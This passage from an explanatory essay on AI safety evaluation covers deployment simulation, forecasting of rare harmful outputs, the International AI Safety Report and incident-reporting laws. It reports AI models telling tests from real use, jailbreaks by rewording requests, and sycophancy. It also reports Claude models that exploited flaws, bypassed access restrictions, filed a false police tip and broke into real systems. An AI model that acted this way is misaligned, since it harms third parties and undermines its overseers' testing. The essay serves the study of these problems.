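|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The simulated conversations look almost exactly like real ones on the first measure, which is expected because real people wrote the messages. The near-perfect detection of ordinary tests is weaker evidence about behaviour than it seems, because the copy had been asked to look for signs of a test and relied largely on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The last two columns come closer to what the model considered while it worked, but they depend on the model writing down its reasons, which future models may do less openly.

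Outside researchers can run a weaker version of the simulation without OpenAI's records. The team repeated it with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In about 64% of cases, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more. An outsider could therefore get a rough early warning, but would often be wrong about which model is safer.

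### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

Even a perfect simulation will miss most failures that are much rarer than the sample is large. Suppose that a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, and the developer simulates one million. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is:

**1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%**

If a model fails in a particular way once in every 10 million conversations, the developer would need to test about 30 million conversations for a 95% chance of seeing that failure. After release, at 100 million conversations a day, it would happen about ten times a day.

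Jones and colleagues try to forecast such failures from tests in which none occurs. A model that refuses a dangerous request once may answer it on the thousandth attempt, so each prompt has some probability, however small, of producing a harmful answer. The researchers estimate this probability for every test prompt and take the ten highest. On a suitable scale, these tend to lie on a straight line, which the researchers extend to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set of prompts.

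To illustrate the extrapolation with invented numbers, suppose the worst prompt in a typical hundred has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of producing instructions for a poison gas, and the worst in a thousand has a one-in-a-thousand chance (10⁻³). The exponent has halved, from −6 to −3, with ten times as many prompts. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will produce instructions about 3% of the time, and the worst of 100,000 about 18%. The developer can therefore forecast the danger before any test prompt has produced instructions.

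The team tried the method on requests for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, and their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. However, the prompts in the small and large sets came from the same source, and the large sets were at most a thousand times the size of the small ones. Real users send billions of messages and change their approach when one fails.

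Later work suggests that these conditions matter a great deal. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that the line can bend beyond the test data, and that a small test set may contain none of the rare prompts that cause the worst failures, so the line describes only ordinary prompts. They propose training models so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This improved the forecasts, but they have tried it only on small models.

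Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) report a better result, also with small models, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They make an unsafe version of a model, sample its answers and correct mathematically for the change. This lets them estimate the probability of a harmful answer from the original model with a tenth to a twentieth of the usual number of samples. They could then use 30% of a set of harmful questions to predict the worst-case risk in the other 70%. But the set consisted of 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, divided at random, so the 30% must have included other rewordings of nearly every question in the 70%.

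The same study shows that an unfamiliar wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the researchers asked how such beliefs could be "most potently spread", the chance rose to 19%.

### From a forecast of misbehaviour to a forecast of harm

Deployment simulation starts from an earlier model's conversations, so it can answer only the weaker form of the question. WildChat's conversations are also field data, so using them does not remove this limit. A company with an entirely new kind of product would have no suitable conversations to replay.

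The simulation also estimates only the misbehaviour rate, so in the invented medical example it would have missed the tenfold rise in medical questions. In OpenAI's results, changes in what users asked contributed much less to the largest errors than faults in the simulated environment did, which is somewhat reassuring for small updates. Williams and colleagues warn, however, that this is weak evidence about a model with substantially new abilities.

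The forecasts were also not especially good for unhealthy emotional reliance, a category that bears closely on users' wellbeing. GPT-5.4 encouraged it in 32.1 of every 100,000 replies, up from 12.6 for GPT-5.2, whereas the simulation had predicted a slight fall to 10.6. The simulation stops after one reply, so it cannot show what happened to these users.

### When the test does the damage

Models increasingly act for their users by running programs and filling in forms. The most realistic way to test this is to let the model work on live systems, but the test can then cause the harm the developer wants to forecast.

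Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases to be minimal, but one of the people affected might disagree. Anderson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* that a Claude model practising tasks on randomly chosen webpages told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about a real murder.

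More serious cases occurred in tests of hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer allows such access by default.

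OpenAI's alternative is to have a second language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' coding work. They gave the imitator the original conversation, a copy of the code, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When another model was asked to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. The method protects live systems from the unreleased model, but it works less well when that model acts very differently from its predecessor, because the imitator can then copy less from the original conversation.

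## How the International AI Safety Report weighs the two kinds of evidence

Governments have to decide how far to trust tests like these and how long to wait for field data. The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) summarizes the science for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the 96 experts who contributed, including nominees of 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026.

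### The 2025 edition

People can type anything into a general-purpose model, in thousands of languages, so developers cannot test it in every situation where people will use it. The 2025 International AI Safety Report concludes that nobody can study a system's diffuse, downstream impacts in a laboratory before its release. This conclusion is about direct study, and an economist might still forecast job losses from an unreleased model based on the effects of earlier ones.

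In this edition, the evaluation gap means that safety tests are not thorough enough for the regulations and company commitments that rely on them. As one example, the experts say that users got around the safety training of OpenAI's o1 model within days of its release. They add that some companies gave evaluators only several days to test a new model.

The experts sort existing methods into four layers, which do not match the divide between tests and field data exactly.

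| Layer | What evaluators do | Possible before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Model tests | Score the model on fixed tasks, as in a benchmark | Yes |
| Red-teaming | Search for inputs that make the system misbehave | Yes |
| Field tests | Examine the risks when people use the system under realistic conditions | In part, with volunteers |
| Long-term impact studies | Follow the effects on people, organisations and society | No |

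Field tests can provide evidence both before and after release, because the experts count uplift studies as field tests and researchers can run uplift studies with an unreleased model. The experts consider all four layers necessary but insufficient, and they want more research on how to combine the results.

The case against model tests in the International AI Safety Report resembles the formula for expected harm. To turn a test score into an estimate of risk, an evaluator has to assume how people will use the model, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for anyone to justify that assumption. Some harms also have no objective definition, so two evaluators can find different amounts of toxicity in the same replies. Deployment simulation, which OpenAI described later, weakens the first objection for small updates because it replaces an assumed mix of uses with a recorded one.

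The experts also want developers to analyse hazards before they build a system, rather than rely only on field data, and they criticise a "build-then-test" culture in AI. In older safety-critical industries, engineers first work out what could go wrong, why and how often, and then decide whether the risk is acceptable. In a hazard and operability study, for instance, a team goes through a design part by part and asks what would happen if each part did too much, too little or nothing.

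One hazard the experts mention is a chatbot that invents a polling station when a voter asks where to go. Before training a model, a developer could ask who would rely on the answer and whether they would have time to find the right place. This analysis needs no test score, but a usage study of an earlier chatbot would greatly improve the estimate of how many voters might ask.

### The 2026 edition

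By 2026, Bengio and colleagues had redefined the evaluation gap as the failure of test results to reliably predict how useful or risky a system is in the real world. Benchmarks often overstate how well a system does practical work, as the virus-laboratory trial suggested, but they can also miss serious faults.

Bengio and colleagues describe three limits of evaluation:

- Many benchmarks do not measure what their makers intend. A model may find shortcuts through multiple-choice questions, for example.
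- Good benchmark scores do not reliably predict good behaviour in use, so researchers also need to examine real deployments.
- Testers cannot anticipate every failure. Some models that had learned to refuse harmful requests complied when researchers put the requests in the past tense.

Evaluation awareness has also become a more immediate concern. In 2025 the experts reported an argument that testing could not assure the safety of advanced agents if they could tell tests from real use. In 2026 they wrote that models now do this more often, which could let dangerous abilities go unnoticed before release.

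The experts also find field data lacking. Incident reporting and monitoring are so sparse that the experts find it difficult to judge how well current safeguards reduce risk or how consistently companies apply them. Outside researchers have little access to real conversations, so it is hard to study whether chatbots weaken people's judgement. Field data can still reveal effects that no model test measures. Early studies found that AI had no effect on total employment, but they found some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

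The second edition is also narrower. It concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the first edition covered. Governments will need other sources of information on these harms.

### Two studies of what benchmarks miss

Bengio and colleagues cite two studies to show that benchmark scores do not predict behaviour in use. Neither one measured real use.

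In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher started with 1,617 real conversations from public data. They rewrote the models' replies in a warmer tone while keeping the content, and trained five models on the rewritten conversations. They then compared the warm models with the originals on questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

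The warm models made more errors on all four sets, by between 4.9 percentage points on trivia and 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.43 points, below the range of 10 to 30 that Bengio and colleagues repeat from the study's abstract. The difference between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Two models trained on cold replies did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth, rather than the extra training, caused the additional errors.

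The warm models scored about the same as the originals on other benchmarks, which covered broad knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests, except that one small model did worse on knowledge. Ibrahim and colleagues found the fault in a laboratory, with questions that any developer could use before release. Their result shows that a developer can miss a fault by choosing the wrong benchmarks, much as OpenAI missed sycophancy in GPT-4o because it had no test for it. It does not support the conclusion Bengio and colleagues draw from it, that some harms surface only during deployment.

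The study does support a narrower concern about timing. If another company makes a released model warmer for its own app, the original developer's tests will have come too early to detect the change. The company would have to repeat those tests before launching the app.

The second study concerns Polaris, a system from the company Hippocratic AI that talks to patients by phone about matters such as follow-up care. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* (Bhimani, Miller and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 307,000 calls, which 6,234 American nurses and doctors helped evaluate. Over four versions, the rate of correct medical advice rose from about 80% to 99.38%. The rate of advice that raised concerns about severe harm rose from 0.06% to 0.10%, then fell to 0.00%.

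Bengio and colleagues refer to these calls as "real interactions", but Hippocratic AI's *Polaris 3.0 Safety Constellation Architecture* describes them as test calls by clinicians the company had hired. It counts them separately from more than 1.85 million patient calls. *Polaris* (2024) reports that nurses played the patients in an earlier round of testing.

The 307,000 calls are therefore better evidence for thorough testing than for field data. They also leave some doubt about how the system would do with real patients, because a nurse playing a patient knows which symptoms matter, whereas the volunteers in the Oxford trial often left out important ones.

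The same company's later work supports the experts' point better. In *Perfecting Human–AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*, Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2026) draw on live patient calls as well as tests. They write that many apparent reasoning errors begin when the system mishears a medicine, swaps a digit in a reading or mistakes a voice in the background for the patient's. A written medical exam cannot reveal these problems because it has no sound. But once a company knows about them, it can add noisy recordings to the tests for its next version.

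### The evidence dilemma

A government that wants field data must decide how long to wait for it, a choice the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma. Rules made early on thin evidence may prove useless or even harmful, but if the government waits for strong evidence, the harm may already have happened. Bengio and colleagues add that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major laws usually take years.

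Waiting for field data is especially risky with open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it, even if the developer later discovers a dangerous fault.

Developers ease the dilemma by making if-then commitments, which are promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches a capability threshold. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Testing can justify this kind of caution with much less information than a forecast of harm would require.

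Governments can also put the burden of proof on the developer by asking for a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The 2025 edition warns that a safety case may omit important risks. It suggests that an outside team prepare an opposing case so a regulator can compare the two.

### Whole systems and standards of proof

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe (2025) responds to the report's first edition from the perspective of system safety, an engineering discipline with decades of experience with software-based systems. He argues that safety belongs to a whole system, including the people and organisations around the software, and not to a model alone. Suppose two hospitals use the same model to draft replies to patients. A nurse at the first has time to check every draft, while a nurse at the second has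 200 to approve in a morning. The model misbehaves at the same rate in both hospitals, but patients at the second are in more danger.

The experts already concede much of this. In 2025 they wrote that risks depend heavily on how and where people use a system, and they described several safety engineering methods. Dobbe acknowledges that they see the need for system safety, but he wants the analysis to include human and organisational factors from the start instead of adding them to a technical analysis.

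In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues answer him only in part. They mention systems-theoretic process analysis, in which engineers start from the losses they want to avoid and examine how people and machines control each step that could lead to those losses. But system safety analysis is one of 14 entries in a table of methods, and the discussion after the table covers only benchmarks, model evaluations and red-teaming.

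A hospital can study its own staffing and procedures before it starts using a model, so Dobbe's argument is not a reason to wait for field data. The model's developer cannot do this for every hospital, school and bank that might become a customer, so much of the work falls to the organisations that use the model.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object to setting the standard of proof too high. They argue that regulators who act only on strong evidence will focus on harms that are easy to measure and neglect those that are diffuse or unprecedented. For example, it is easier to put a dollar figure on fraud losses than on a gradual loss of trust in what people read. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries delayed regulation by demanding more evidence.

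Casper was in the writing group for both editions, and the report accepts several of his premises. The 2025 edition says that long-term social trends have too many possible causes for researchers to attribute them easily to AI. The 2026 edition adds that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that developers hold much of the evidence outsiders need.

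The criticism applies to field data as well as tests, because incident databases mostly contain harms that someone has noticed and made public. Casper and his co-authors therefore want regulation to aim first at producing better evidence. This is a sensible response to the dilemma, since a duty to report is less burdensome than a ban if the feared harm never appears.

### Steps towards better field data

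Some recent steps are voluntary. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after deployment, but the institute cannot force companies to share what they find. The Singapore Consensus, which has a 2026 edition, is a statement by AI scientists from several countries on research priorities, including how to assess and control risks. It could lead to better methods, but it does not require anyone to report.

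California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does create one. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law covers four kinds of incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
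- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers similarly severe incidents and gives large developers 72 hours to report them.

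These laws could reveal rare and dangerous failures that companies might otherwise keep quiet, including some that have not yet hurt anyone. But they leave out most of the harms that usage studies try to find. If a chatbot's bad medical answers harmed 100 people in 100 separate conversations, SB 53 would not require its developer to report the harm. The law also would not cover emotional reliance, job losses or the flattery in GPT-4o. The EU's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, and they can include serious harm to one person's health, but a developer can report such harm only if it finds out about it.

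California also exempts individual reports from its public-records law, so the public will see only the anonymised summaries that the state publishes each year, starting in 2027. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires companies to report how many conversations people have with a model or what they use it for, so researchers still won't be able to calculate a rate of incidents.
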